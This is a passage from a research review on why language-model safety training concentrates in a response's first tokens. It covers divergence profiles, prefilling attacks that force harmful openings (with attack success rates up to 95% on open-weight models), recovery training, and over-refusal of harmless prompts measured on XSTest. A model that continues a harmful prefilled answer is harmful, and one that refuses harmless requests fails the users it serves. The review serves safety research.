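Fine-tuning results also leave it uncertain how much the choice of tokens contributes. Wang and colleagues proposed a penalty that keeps a fine-tuned model's probabilities for the safety tokens close to the aligned model's. On news classification, the HarmBench rate was 73.0% with a penalty on the whole vocabulary. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, and weighting the tokens by importance lowered it to 51.5%. The rate fell most, to 10.5%, when they also took reference probabilities from a copy of the aligned model that was not given the harmful prompt.

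Li, An and colleagues (2026) also work with 50 tokens in *SafeSteer* but choose them differently. They add a signal to a model's internal activations that makes it refuse even harmless requests, then compare its token probabilities with the unmodified model's, using the logarithm of the ratio instead of the difference. A token that goes from 0.30 to 0.60 has a difference of 0.30 and a log ratio of 0.69, while one that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a difference of 0.0099 and a log ratio of 4.6. Because rare tokens can have extreme ratios, they take the top few tokens at each position and keep the 50 that appear most often.

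Li and colleagues then used 100 harmful prompts to train models to match the refusing version on only those 50 tokens, at every position. The average attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and its average score on general tasks did not drop. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. These models were already aligned, so the experiment shows that a narrow change can strengthen refusal but doesn't show that the original safety training was equally narrow.

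### High divergence is not always about safety

Post-training also teaches a model to be helpful, follow a conversation and format its answers, all of which contributes to its divergence from the base model. Bach and colleagues looked for tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does. Most of the common ones were punctuation, formatting marks and ordinary words, and few were explicitly harmful. For this analysis they compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the aligned version of the earlier Llama 3 8B, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

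The same happens when researchers look for behavioural differences between models for reasons other than safety. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used KL divergence to find the points in a response where two models' predictions differ most, and had each model continue from there. The differences were mostly low-level, such as how a model marks off mathematical formulas or whether it uses headings.

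Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, measured how much of the divergence concerns safety. Like Fu and colleagues, they compared a model with a copy of itself that was instructed to refuse. About 8% of the tokens in the model's replies accounted for 80% of the total divergence. They sorted these tokens by what each version of the model would most likely have written next. A change from "make" to "check" counted as relevant to safety, while changes in punctuation or task-specific words did not. By this count, 71.0% of the high-divergence tokens were irrelevant to safety, and they accounted for 51.7% of the group's divergence. The safety-relevant tokens were therefore roughly 2% of all tokens and accounted for a little under 40% of the total divergence. The exact shares depend on the sorting rules, but a large part of any peak could be a change of style.

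### What a profile leaves open

The text that the models read affects the result, and researchers choose it differently:

| Work | Models compared | Text that both models read |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, first profile | Aligned and base | Harmful answers by a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Qi and colleagues, second profile | Fine-tuned and aligned | The fine-tuned model's replies |
| Wang and colleagues | Aligned and base | The aligned model's replies |
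| Fu and colleagues | One model with and without an instruction to refuse | Its replies without the instruction |
| Ma and colleagues | One model before and after training to assess requests first | The reply of the original chat model |

The choice of response text can affect the divergence at every position except the first, which has no response text before it. The same model can therefore have very different profiles on a refusal and on a harmful answer. Ma and colleagues' profile uses a reply that contains no assessment of the request, because the original chat model does not write one. On the same chart, they mark where the trained model's decision usually falls in its own replies, and they observe that the divergence peaks nearby. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two sets of positions come from different texts.

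A low divergence late in a response is also ambiguous. Suppose that the aligned and base models make identical predictions 20 tokens into a harmful answer, so the divergence is zero. The aligned model is unsafe at that point if both models give a 1% probability to breaking off, but it is likely to stop if both give 90%. When the text is a refusal, a low divergence may only mean that the base model could already continue a refusal. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to let the model write and see what it does.

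Nor does a peak at the start show that repeated wording caused it. Suppose that at position 1 the base model gives refusals a total probability of 0.05, divided equally among 16 opening tokens, and the aligned model gives them 0.95. If the aligned model also divides its share equally, and the compliant openings keep their relative probabilities, the divergence is 2.65 nats, as in the two-outcome example. If it puts the whole 0.95 on a single opening, the divergence is

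$$2.65 + 0.95 \ln 16 = 5.28 \text{ nats}$$

Repetition doubles the peak in this example, but the model with varied refusals has a peak too. A high peak doesn't establish repetition, because the calculation treats each prompt separately. A model that always used the same opening for a given request, but a different opening for each request, would also have a divergence of 5.28 nats. Lyu and colleagues derive a front-loaded profile from the small gradients that late tokens produce in training, without reference to stock wording.

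## What happens when a response is made to start differently?

Prefilling means fixing the first tokens of a model's reply. If safety training teaches a style triggered at the start of a response (link C), then a base model prefilled with a refusal opening should behave much like an aligned model, and an aligned model prefilled with some other opening should behave much like a base model. Qi and colleagues tested both predictions.

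The two tests measure different parts of the same sum. If $o$ stands for an opening, the probability of a harmful response to a prompt $x$ is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid x) \, P(\text{harm} \mid x, o)$$

Training can make a model safer by changing how often it uses each opening, $P(o \mid x)$, or what it writes after an opening, $P(\text{harm} \mid x, o)$. Prefilling fixes the opening, so it measures only what comes after.

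### A refusal opening on a base model

Qi and colleagues gave the 330 HEx-PHI instructions to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They began each reply with one of five refusal openings and let the model finish it. GPT-4 judged the following percentages of the replies harmful:

| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
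| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The aligned versions of the two models scored 0% and 2.1% with no fixed opening. The base models were therefore about as safe as the aligned models when their responses started with "I apologize, but I cannot". Qi and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, since text that starts to decline something usually goes on to decline it.

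Longer refusal openings worked better than shorter ones. Adding "fulfill" to "I cannot" removed about two thirds of the harmful replies that remained with the shorter opening, in both models. Adding "but I cannot" to "I apologize" removed 85% of them for Llama and 93% for Gemma. A likely reason is that the short phrases can also begin sentences that aren't refusals. A writer can apologize for the length of an answer and then give it, or write "I cannot stress enough" and continue with advice. Nearly all natural sentences that begin with "I cannot fulfill" are refusals.

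Wording matters because some phrases commit the reply to a refusal more firmly than others. The base models had not learned any of these phrases from safety data, so repetition in that data can't explain why the phrases work. Several differently worded openings had a large effect, which suggests that a model could rely on its opening words for safety just as easily after training on many refusal openings as on one. The results also suggest that if a developer replaced firm openings with softer ones such as "I apologize", the model might more often begin to refuse and then answer anyway.

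The same experiment shows that safety training changed more than the first two words of a reply. When both versions of Llama began with "I cannot", the aligned version gave no harmful replies, while the base version gave them to 16.4% of the prompts, or about 54 of the 330. The gap is smaller for Gemma. The aligned Gemma starts almost all of its replies with "I am unable". That opening was enough to remove most of the base model's harmful replies, lowering its rate to 3.9%, compared with 0% for the aligned model.

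These figures may make the base models look better than they are, because GPT-4 judged whether replies were harmful, not whether they were refusals. A reply that apologizes and then drifts into unrelated text counts as safe, even though it is a poor refusal.

### A different opening on an aligned model

For the opposite test, Qi and colleagues took the harmful answers from their divergence profile, used the first few tokens of each as the start of an aligned model's reply, and let the model generate the rest. As they fixed more tokens, the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

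In terms of the sum above, aligned models are safe in normal use largely because they almost never choose such openings. When one is supplied, they often go on to write something harmful, but not always. Some replies stayed harmless even after several tokens of a harmful answer, and the Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same instructions with no opening supplied. The aligned models therefore seem to keep some of their safety past the opening.

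Fixing the opening tokens of a response makes it hard to tell how far into the response safety training reaches, because fixing more tokens changes two things. The model starts further from the positions where safety training had the most effect, and it has more of a harmful answer to continue. A model that fails after ten fixed tokens may have learned nothing about refusing at the eleventh, or it may have learned to refuse there, but not strongly enough to outweigh ten tokens of a detailed answer.

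A reply can also start without a refusal when nobody has forced its opening, because random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely first token. If an aligned model begins one in 100 replies to harmful requests without a refusal, and 55% of those replies are harmful, about one harmful request in 180 gets a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers could get harmful replies from aligned models just by changing the sampling settings.

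### Open and closed models in 2026

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, but newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have the same weakness. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 of them from six providers and got harmful responses from every one, often with success rates above 95%.

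The company behind a closed model decides whether users can write the start of its replies. Anthropic used to recommend this in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, as a way to skip introductions and enforce a format. Some developers also used it to get past unnecessary refusals, according to the company's current guide, *Prompting best practices*. Starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, however, a request that ends with a partly written reply returns an error.

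The guide gives the practical reason that newer models follow instructions well enough to make prefilling unnecessary for most of its uses. Older Claude models still accept prefilled replies, and developers can still insert complete messages in the model's name earlier in a conversation.

Removing the feature blocks the most direct way to exploit a shallow model, but it doesn't change how the model would continue a harmful opening. Outside researchers also can't repeat Qi and colleagues' second experiment on the newest Claude models without special access, so the public evidence on these models comes mainly from Anthropic and the groups it works with.

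Anthropic still tests for this weakness. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, describes an automated audit with about 2,900 sessions per model. Another AI model runs each session and can insert harmful messages in the tested model's name. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to these insertions as the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more susceptible than Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. Both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 continued prefilled misaligned actions more readily. Anthropic did not consider this behavior fully novel or actively dangerous.

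The audit measures the effect of inserting complete messages. Qi and colleagues instead prefilled part of a reply, which Anthropic describes as the more powerful technique, so the audit scores aren't comparable with the success rates for open-weight models.

A model can also become less resistant to prefilling while becoming safer in other ways. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to prefilling. So much changes between two model versions that little can be inferred about the cause from this comparison.

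### Models that detect a foreign opening

Prefilling assumes that a model treats the supplied text as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption with harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They avoided harmful questions because a model might reject a harmful opening for its content without detecting that someone else wrote it. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven phrasings, then supplied text arguing for the other answer.

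Researchers inserted text into the model's output and recorded whether it returned to its usual answer, and whether it recognised the insertion when asked afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its usual answer, depending on where they placed the text, and never mistook its own writing for inserted text. When they inserted text into its reasoning, it returned to its usual answer 48.6% of the time.

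The setup closest to the experiments on harmful requests fixed roughly the first 25 words of the answer. In 28% of these cases, Opus 4.5 recognized the text as foreign but still followed the supplied preference. In another 12%, it returned to its own preference without recognizing the text as foreign. Detecting an insertion and resisting it therefore seem to be largely separate abilities, and they were almost uncorrelated across all the models.

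A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model identified the inserted text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. Across the eight models, the odds of departing from the inserted text were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when that text argued against the model's usual choice.

Prefilling tests usually take their harmful openings from another model. If the tested model breaks off because the opening doesn't match its own writing, a low attack success rate overstates how well it would recover from a harmful start of its own. The testing software accidentally introduces some of the cues that the text isn't the model's own. In one set of transcripts, it had added hidden formatting tags to the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text.

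The finding about preferences is also relevant to link C. If a model's preferences affected only its first few tokens, we wouldn't expect it to reverse an answer 25 words in. Refusals may work differently, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues did not measure how often models recover from harmful openings.

### Is stock wording the reason?

The experiments so far don't show that repeated openings in the training refusals cause models to fail after prefilling, so these failures don't yet support the argument that stock wording is to blame. The aligned models that Qi and colleagues tested began nearly all their refusals with the same one or two phrases, so there was no model with varied refusals to compare them with. Such a model might fail just as often, because it could learn many ways to begin a refusal without learning what to do after a harmful beginning.

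The rival account predicts this outcome, since a base model can complete a refusal from any of sixteen openings, just as it can from one. Qi and colleagues also made models more resistant to prefilling by training them on recovery examples, which start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. But these examples change where the refusal comes in the response, so they don't isolate the effect of wording.

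A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same harmful prompts. The refusals in one copy's training data would all begin with the same phrase, while those in the other's would use sixteen equally common openings of similar length and equal firmness, followed by the same explanations. Firmness matters because, in the base-model results, a loose opening such as "I apologize" is a weaker refusal than "I apologize, but I cannot".

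The researchers would first check that both models refuse equally often in normal use, because otherwise a difference after prefilling might only mean that one model had learned to refuse more strongly. Then they would start both models' replies with the same non-refusing openings. If 55% of replies were harmful from the model trained on one refusal opening and 54% from the model trained on sixteen, repetition would not be the cause of the failure. If the second figure were 20%, repetition would explain much of the failure, which would support link C.

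The choice of fixed opening could hide the effect of varying the refusal wording. After a long, detailed start to a harmful answer, both models might fail to refuse almost every time, whatever their training. A neutral start, such as a few words that only restate the subject of the request, would be a more sensitive test because it removes the usual refusal opening without committing the reply to an answer. If the model trained on one refusal opening failed after neutral starts and the model trained on sixteen did not, the first had most likely tied its refusals to a particular phrase. If both failed, varying the wording would not have made the second model better at refusing once its reply had begun in some other way.

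## Would varied refusals still leave safety in the first few tokens?

Link B is the claim that repeated refusals confine the effect of safety training to the start of a response. Most other explanations researchers have proposed would apply to any set of refusals, however varied. If those explanations are right, training a model on sixteen refusal openings would leave its safety about as concentrated in the first few tokens as training it on one.

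### Replies that training leaves out

Qi and colleagues trace shallowness to a gap in the training material, which almost never shows a refusal after a harmful start.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token from the prompt and the response so far. In a set of ordinary refusals, the response so far is always the beginning of a refusal after the first token, whether the set has one opening or sixteen and whether people or models wrote it. No example shows the model how to stop partway through a harmful answer, though training may still affect how it continues one, because the same parameters produce its predictions at every position.

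Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own replies, so the gap grows as training succeeds. If a model starts 99.9% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, only about 10 in 10,000 start another way, and the model can learn how to continue after such an opening only from those.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives a formula for this effect. Suppose every finished response has a harm score between 0 and 1, and let $h_t$ be the expected score once the first $t$ tokens are known. The contribution of position $t$ to the gradient of expected harm is

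$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

If the expected harm is the same whichever token comes next, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. Young calls the average squared change in expected harm at a position its harm information:

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\big]$$

The size of $G_t$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$.

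Suppose a model opens with a refusal half the time, and that those replies are harmless. After any other opening, it breaks off at the second token in 20% of cases and otherwise writes a harmful answer. Expected harm is 0.4 before the first token, then 0 after a refusal opening or 0.8 after any other. The harm information is 0.16 at the first token, 0.08 at the second and zero after that. If training then raises the share of refusal openings to 99%, the second token's harm information falls to 0.0016, a fiftieth of what it was. The model still breaks off only 20% of the time when it doesn't open with a refusal, and training now gives it very little signal to do so more often.

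This calculation doesn't depend on how the refusals are worded. Expected harm is zero after any of sixteen refusal openings, just as it is when there is only one.

Young also proves that the gradient is exactly zero beyond the "harm horizon", the position at which the tokens so far determine whether the response is harmful. But in the prefilling experiments by Qi and colleagues, some replies stayed harmless after several tokens of a harmful answer, so later tokens still had some influence on harm and could have received a small gradient. Young adds that training uses a reward model's estimate of harm, which may be wrong.

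### Why later refusal tokens teach little

Lyu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about supervised fine-tuning and DPO by a different route. They start from autoregressive consistency, which they define as a property of the base model. Beyond some position $t_c$ in a response, the model is nearly certain of each next token:

$$P_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

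Here $\epsilon$ is small. Lyu and colleagues assume that this holds for both refusals and harmful answers, since the base model can continue either. The definition doesn't fix $t_c$, and the argument explains shallowness only if $t_c$ falls within the first few tokens.

The softmax function turns a model's token scores into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all the probability, a small change in the scores barely moves any of the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues make this exact with a matrix $A_t$, which contains the derivative of every token's probability with respect to every token's score. The sum of its squared entries is at most $1 - p^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the actual next token. If $p$ exceeds $1-\epsilon$, then

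$$\|A_t\|^2 < 2\epsilon$$

The next step goes from scores to parameters. If $C$ is an upper limit on how fast the scores change with the parameters, the gradient of the probabilities is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The gradient of a token's loss, $-\log p$, is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so its size is below

$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about $0.14\,C$, so later refusal tokens contribute little to each update, and most of the change comes from the tokens before $t_c$.

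DPO can have the same problem even though its rejected responses are harmful answers, which contain the contexts that ordinary refusals lack. Its gradient is a weighted difference between the token gradients of the refusal and those of the harmful answer. If the base model is nearly certain of the later tokens in both, the gradients for those tokens are small.

The argument so far covers one update from the base model, and Lyu and colleagues extend it by induction. Each update makes the model slightly less certain about later tokens, which increases $\epsilon$ somewhat, but the gradients at those tokens stay small as long as $\epsilon$ does. After a limited number of small updates, the aligned model's predictions at later positions are still close to the base model's.

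### Testing the premises

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, far below near-certainty. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many words could continue a sentence equally well, and that the result supports a softer version of the assumption.

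The proof doesn't carry over to the softer version, because its limit is too loose to be useful at the measured probabilities. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, it limits a later token's gradient to $2C$. But the gradient of any token's loss with respect to the scores is never larger than $\sqrt{2}$, so a tighter limit of $\sqrt{2}\,C$ holds without any assumption about certainty.

Tokens can also vary widely around an average probability of 0.5. If every later token had a probability of 0.5, the average loss would be 0.69. If half had a probability of 0.95 and half 0.05, the average probability would still be 0.5, but the average loss would be 1.52, and the unlikely half would produce gradients nearly as large as those at the opening.

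The induction covers only a limited amount of training, because it caps the total distance the parameters can move to guarantee that later predictions stay close to the base model's. Suppose that $\epsilon$ starts at 0.01 and that the later probabilities may change by 0.05. If the same constants applied at the first token, this cap would let its probabilities change by at most about 0.10, too little to raise a refusal token from 0.02 to 0.95. The theorem therefore describes either the start of training or a model whose first-token probabilities are far more sensitive to parameter changes than its later ones.

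A base model might realistically give the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and each later token 0.6. The first token then has a loss of 3.91 and the later ones 0.51 each. The gradient on the token's own score is 0.98 for the first and 0.40 for the others. The first token gets the strongest signal, but in a 100-token refusal the other 99 have a combined loss of 50.6, so the first accounts for only 7% of the total loss.

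Averaging over examples may instead be what keeps those later tokens from changing the model. Across training examples that share a context, the average gradient on a token's score is the model's probability for that token minus the token's share in the data. If 60% of refusals continue with a certain word and the base model gives that word a probability of 0.6, the gradients from different examples cancel out. At the first token, where the base model gives a probability of 0.02 to an opening that 95% of the refusals use, the average gradient is −0.93, so training strongly pushes that probability up.

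This version of the rival account needs a weaker premise than Lyu and colleagues use. It requires only that the base model's predictions match how refusals in the data continue, even if those predictions are uncertain.

The averaging argument complicates link B. If every refusal in a dataset continues with the same sentence, each word of that sentence has a share of 1. A base model that gives each of those words a probability of 0.6 starts with an average gradient of −0.4 on each, which shrinks as it learns the sentence. Repeating whole refusals should therefore change the model's predictions later in a refusal than natural wording would. But this would teach the model to recite a stock sentence without teaching it to break off a harmful answer.

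Lyu and colleagues also tested further training on ordinary refusals, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten passes on the 256 refusals, mixed with harmless examples to preserve its other abilities. When they then started the model's reply with the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 75.3%, and with 100 tokens it was 84.3%. The rates were almost the same, from 76.6% to 85.8%, when the harmful passage came partway through a refusal. Starting with a refusal did not protect the model, which is hard to explain if the weakness lies only in how its replies open.

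These rates may be too high, because Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so rambling or harmless text would count too. Bach and colleagues, whose human raters counted only responses with the highest harm score, found a rate of 23.0% for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, though they used different prompts and openings.

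### Do later positions get too little signal?

Bach and colleagues describe later positions as undertrained. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because their chains of dependency in the loss are shorter, while the signal to later tokens weakens over a longer context. They also argue that early tokens receive gradients from the loss at every later position, whereas a late token affects only the loss at its own position. Lyu and colleagues instead argue that later refusal tokens have small gradients because the base model has little left to learn there.

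The point about longer chains is doubtful. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, every position can draw directly on every earlier one. The gradient from the loss at position 100 passes back through the same number of layers as the gradient from the loss at position 1. Each response token also has its own term in the loss, so training supervises late tokens as directly as early ones. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position but do not report its values, so they give no measurements to support their explanation.

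Bach and colleagues rely on tokens that the base model favours over the aligned model, which they call "base-favored tokens" and interpret as signs of incomplete learning. But probabilities add up to 1, so when training raises the probability of some tokens it must lower that of others, and those become base-favored. Base-favored tokens therefore show that training has changed the model's predictions at a position. In harmful contexts, Bach and colleagues counted about 45 of them at the first three positions and about 35 from the fifteenth position on. If these tokens marked undertrained positions, there should be more of them later in the response.

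Bach and colleagues also ran a second, more informative experiment. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, they lowered the scores of tokens that its base model scored higher than it did, in proportion to the gap between the two scores. This exaggerated whatever difference safety training had made. When responses were forced to begin with the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the change reduced the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%.

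This result counts against the strictest form of the rival account. If the aligned model predicted the same tokens as its base model after a harmful opening, there would be no difference to exaggerate. Young allows for some difference, since parameter changes that improve the opening also affect later predictions, but proves that beyond the harm horizon these effects aren't correlated with harm. Exaggerating them shouldn't make replies safe. However, the fifth token may still lie within the horizon, and the intervention was drastic, raising the divergence from the base model to 6–10 nats per token. Accuracy on most standard benchmarks changed by no more than a point or two, but benchmarks don't show whether the continuations of harmful openings still made sense.

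Young's theory suggests a cleaner test that measures both the late divergence and the probability that the model breaks off a harmful answer. If the aligned model differs from its base at late positions but is no more likely to stop, the late change is unrelated to safety. That could be true of the 0.5 nats of late divergence that Bach and colleagues found.

Bach and colleagues then built the penalty on base-favored tokens into training. They used 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers, together with mathematics problems to preserve general ability:

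| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Models can evidently learn to behave more safely after a harmful opening when their training includes partly written harmful answers. This fits Qi and colleagues' explanation, that ordinary data lacks such examples, better than the idea that a signal fades with distance. However, the new training also used a different loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

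The concentration on early tokens isn't unique to refusals either. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut the responses in preference data short at various points, trained reward models and DPO models on what remained, and found that the signal distinguishing preferred responses often lies in the early tokens. If this is true of all kinds of preference data, stock refusals can't be the only cause of the concentration.

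### What varied openings should change

These arguments imply a prediction about varied wording that Lyu and colleagues, Young, and Bach and colleagues neither state nor test. Suppose a dataset divides its refusals equally among $m$ openings, each with a different first token, and the prompt doesn't indicate which one will follow. The best a model can do is give each opening a probability of $1/m$, so its average loss on the first token can't fall below $\ln m$, which is 2.77 nats for sixteen openings.

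Compare a dataset that has one opening with a dataset that has sixteen. In both cases the base model gives the refusal openings a total probability of 0.05 and training raises the total to 0.95:

| | One opening | Sixteen openings |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's probability for each opening | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Aligned model's probability for each opening | 0.95 | 0.059 |
| Average first-token loss before training | 3.00 | 5.77 |
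| Average first-token loss after training | 0.05 | 2.82 |
| Fall in loss | 2.94 | 2.94 |

The loss falls by the same amount in both cases because the drop depends only on the total probability of refusing, which rises by a factor of 19 in each. The loss that remains with sixteen openings reflects uncertainty about which wording comes next. Individual examples still produce gradients, but these average to zero once the model's probabilities match each opening's share of the data.

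The base model can continue any of the sixteen refusals after the first token, just as it usually completed the five in the refusal-prefix experiment. Training on varied refusals should therefore spread the first-token decision over more words without moving it deeper into the response. The divergence profile should still fall after the opening, and the model should still tend to continue a harmful answer that someone else has started.

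Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeShortcut-Align* that standardised refusal openings are so easy to predict that the loss collapses early in supervised fine-tuning. Training then stops before the model has learned to judge the intent behind a request, an effect known as gradient starvation. If so, varied openings might help extend safety beyond the first few tokens by keeping the loss high for longer.

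But the loss that variety adds comes from the choice of words, and the table shows that the part of the loss that depends on refusing falls by the same amount either way. Liu and colleagues' training curves come from reinforcement learning, where the reward levelled off near its maximum after about 100 steps and the updates then shrank. The reward would level off just as early for a model that refused in sixteen ways, provided the judge accepted them all. Liu and colleagues' mathematical support for the effect is a heuristic analysis of a simplified model.

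The prediction assumes that each opening makes clear that a refusal has begun. Some varied refusals start neutrally, for example by restating the subject of the request or acknowledging that it is difficult. Suppose such an opening runs for ten tokens and the base model then gives a refusal a probability of only 0.05. The loss at the eleventh token is 3.00, so training would change the model strongly there. That could make safety somewhat deeper because the refusal comes later. A dataset in which every refusal had the same neutral opening would have the same effect.

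Repeated openings may also make refusal easier to remove by editing the model's internals, because examples that share a first token produce gradients that point in similar directions. This effect is separate from how many tokens deep the safety training reaches.

The experiment that trains one copy of a base model on a single refusal opening and another on sixteen could also test this prediction. Researchers would compare both copies with the base model on the same harmful answers. The prediction would fail if the copy trained on sixteen openings still differed from the base model much deeper into those answers than the other copy did, and broke them off more often. Scoring the test with a list of refusal phrases would make the copy with varied refusals appear less safe than it is, because the list would miss some of its refusals.

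### A decision before the first word

Some evidence suggests that whether a model refuses is determined before it writes anything. Chat software wraps each message in a chat template, markers that show who is speaking. The markers between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply are the same every time. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, call these markers the template region and argue that safety depends too heavily on them.

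They studied six aligned models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same number of tokens. They first looked at attention weights, which show how much the model draws on each earlier position when it computes the next token. At the last position before the reply, many attention heads (the components that compute these weights) drew more on the template region and less on the request itself when the request was harmful than when it was harmless.

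Leong and colleagues used activation patching to test whether this affects behaviour. They ran a model on a harmful request but replaced its internal activations at certain positions with those from a harmless request, then measured how much the probability of complying rose. Replacing activations in the template region raised this probability much more than replacing those in the request.

Part of this effect is unavoidable. A model computes its first token from the last position of the template, so any information about the request that affects that token must pass through there. The size of the difference still suggests that by the time the reply begins, the model relies more on a summary of the request than on the request itself. Varied refusal openings wouldn't obviously change this, because the template is identical in every training example and the model could base its decision on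 the same positions whether it used one opening or sixteen.

Liu and colleagues found a related weakness in models trained to reason before they answer. When they removed the template but left the request unchanged, aligned models handled a smaller share of harmful requests safely on every benchmark tested. The drop may not be specific to safety, because a model without its template may also stop behaving like a chat assistant. To reduce the dependence on the template, Liu and colleagues trained models to give the same safe response when they could not attend to the template tokens. The full method, which also adds harmless requests containing suspicious words, cut the loss of safety by up to 72% without relying on more varied refusals.

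Models' activations also seem to contain information about harm after the reply has begun. Leong and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect harmful requests from the template region. The same probes could identify harmful content while the model was writing its response. Attack success rates fell substantially when they used the probes to trigger a correction to the activations during generation. Information about the harm was evidently present during the response but didn't make the models stop. More varied refusal openings would not by themselves teach models to stop partway through a harmful answer, because the training examples would still contain no such answers to interrupt.

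## Does repeated wording teach a model to refuse by surface cues?

Varying the wording of refusals may not make safety extend deeper into a response, but it could still change which requests a model refuses. A model that refuses by surface cues might refuse a question about how to kill a Python process because it contains the word "kill". Kim and Kim tested whether repeated refusal wording makes such false refusals more common. They kept the harmful requests and the reasons for refusing them the same, and changed the wording of the refusal sentence.

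### Moving, removing and rewording the refusal statement

Kim and Kim used base models so that earlier safety training couldn't interfere. They chose four with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, and trained each one for 200 steps on their mix of 1,024 ordinary and 256 safety examples.

The main measure is the compliance rate, the share of prompts that the model answers. It should be high on XSTest, whose 250 harmless prompts sound risky ("How do I terminate a C program?"), and low on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were:

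| Safety responses in training | XSTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Same statement in the middle of the rationale | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Same statement at the end | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Refusal statement only | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 0.44 | 0.02 |
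| Rationale only | 0.71 | 0.02 |

With the usual format, the model refused 61% of the harmless prompts. Varying the wording of the statement reduced that to 45%, and leaving only the rationale reduced it to 29%. Rewording the statement therefore achieved half the reduction that removing it did, while compliance with AdvBench stayed at 0.02.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct put the responses into a common format and was instructed to keep the wording of any existing refusal. The refusal statements in the stock version are therefore as repetitive as those in the original dataset, but not all identical. The varied version used 15 hand-written sentences, each about 17 times. The experiment compared natural repetition with moderate variety, and a larger contrast might have a larger effect.

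Length does not explain the benefit of the rationale. Refusal statements alone averaged 89 characters, against 361 for the rationales. When Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of each rationale, the average fell to 98 characters, but the XSTest rate was 0.74, compared with 0.48 for refusal statements alone. Rationales that named the requested action gave a rate of 0.80, while those that referred only to "this kind of behavior" gave 0.66. Stock explanations therefore seem to have a harmful effect separate from that of stock openings.

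### Rewording helped two models out of four

The Llama result is among the most favourable to varied wording:

| Model | XSTest, stock statement first | XSTest, stock statement last | XSTest, varied statement first | XSTest, rationale only | AdvBench, stock statement first | AdvBench, varied statement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
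| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

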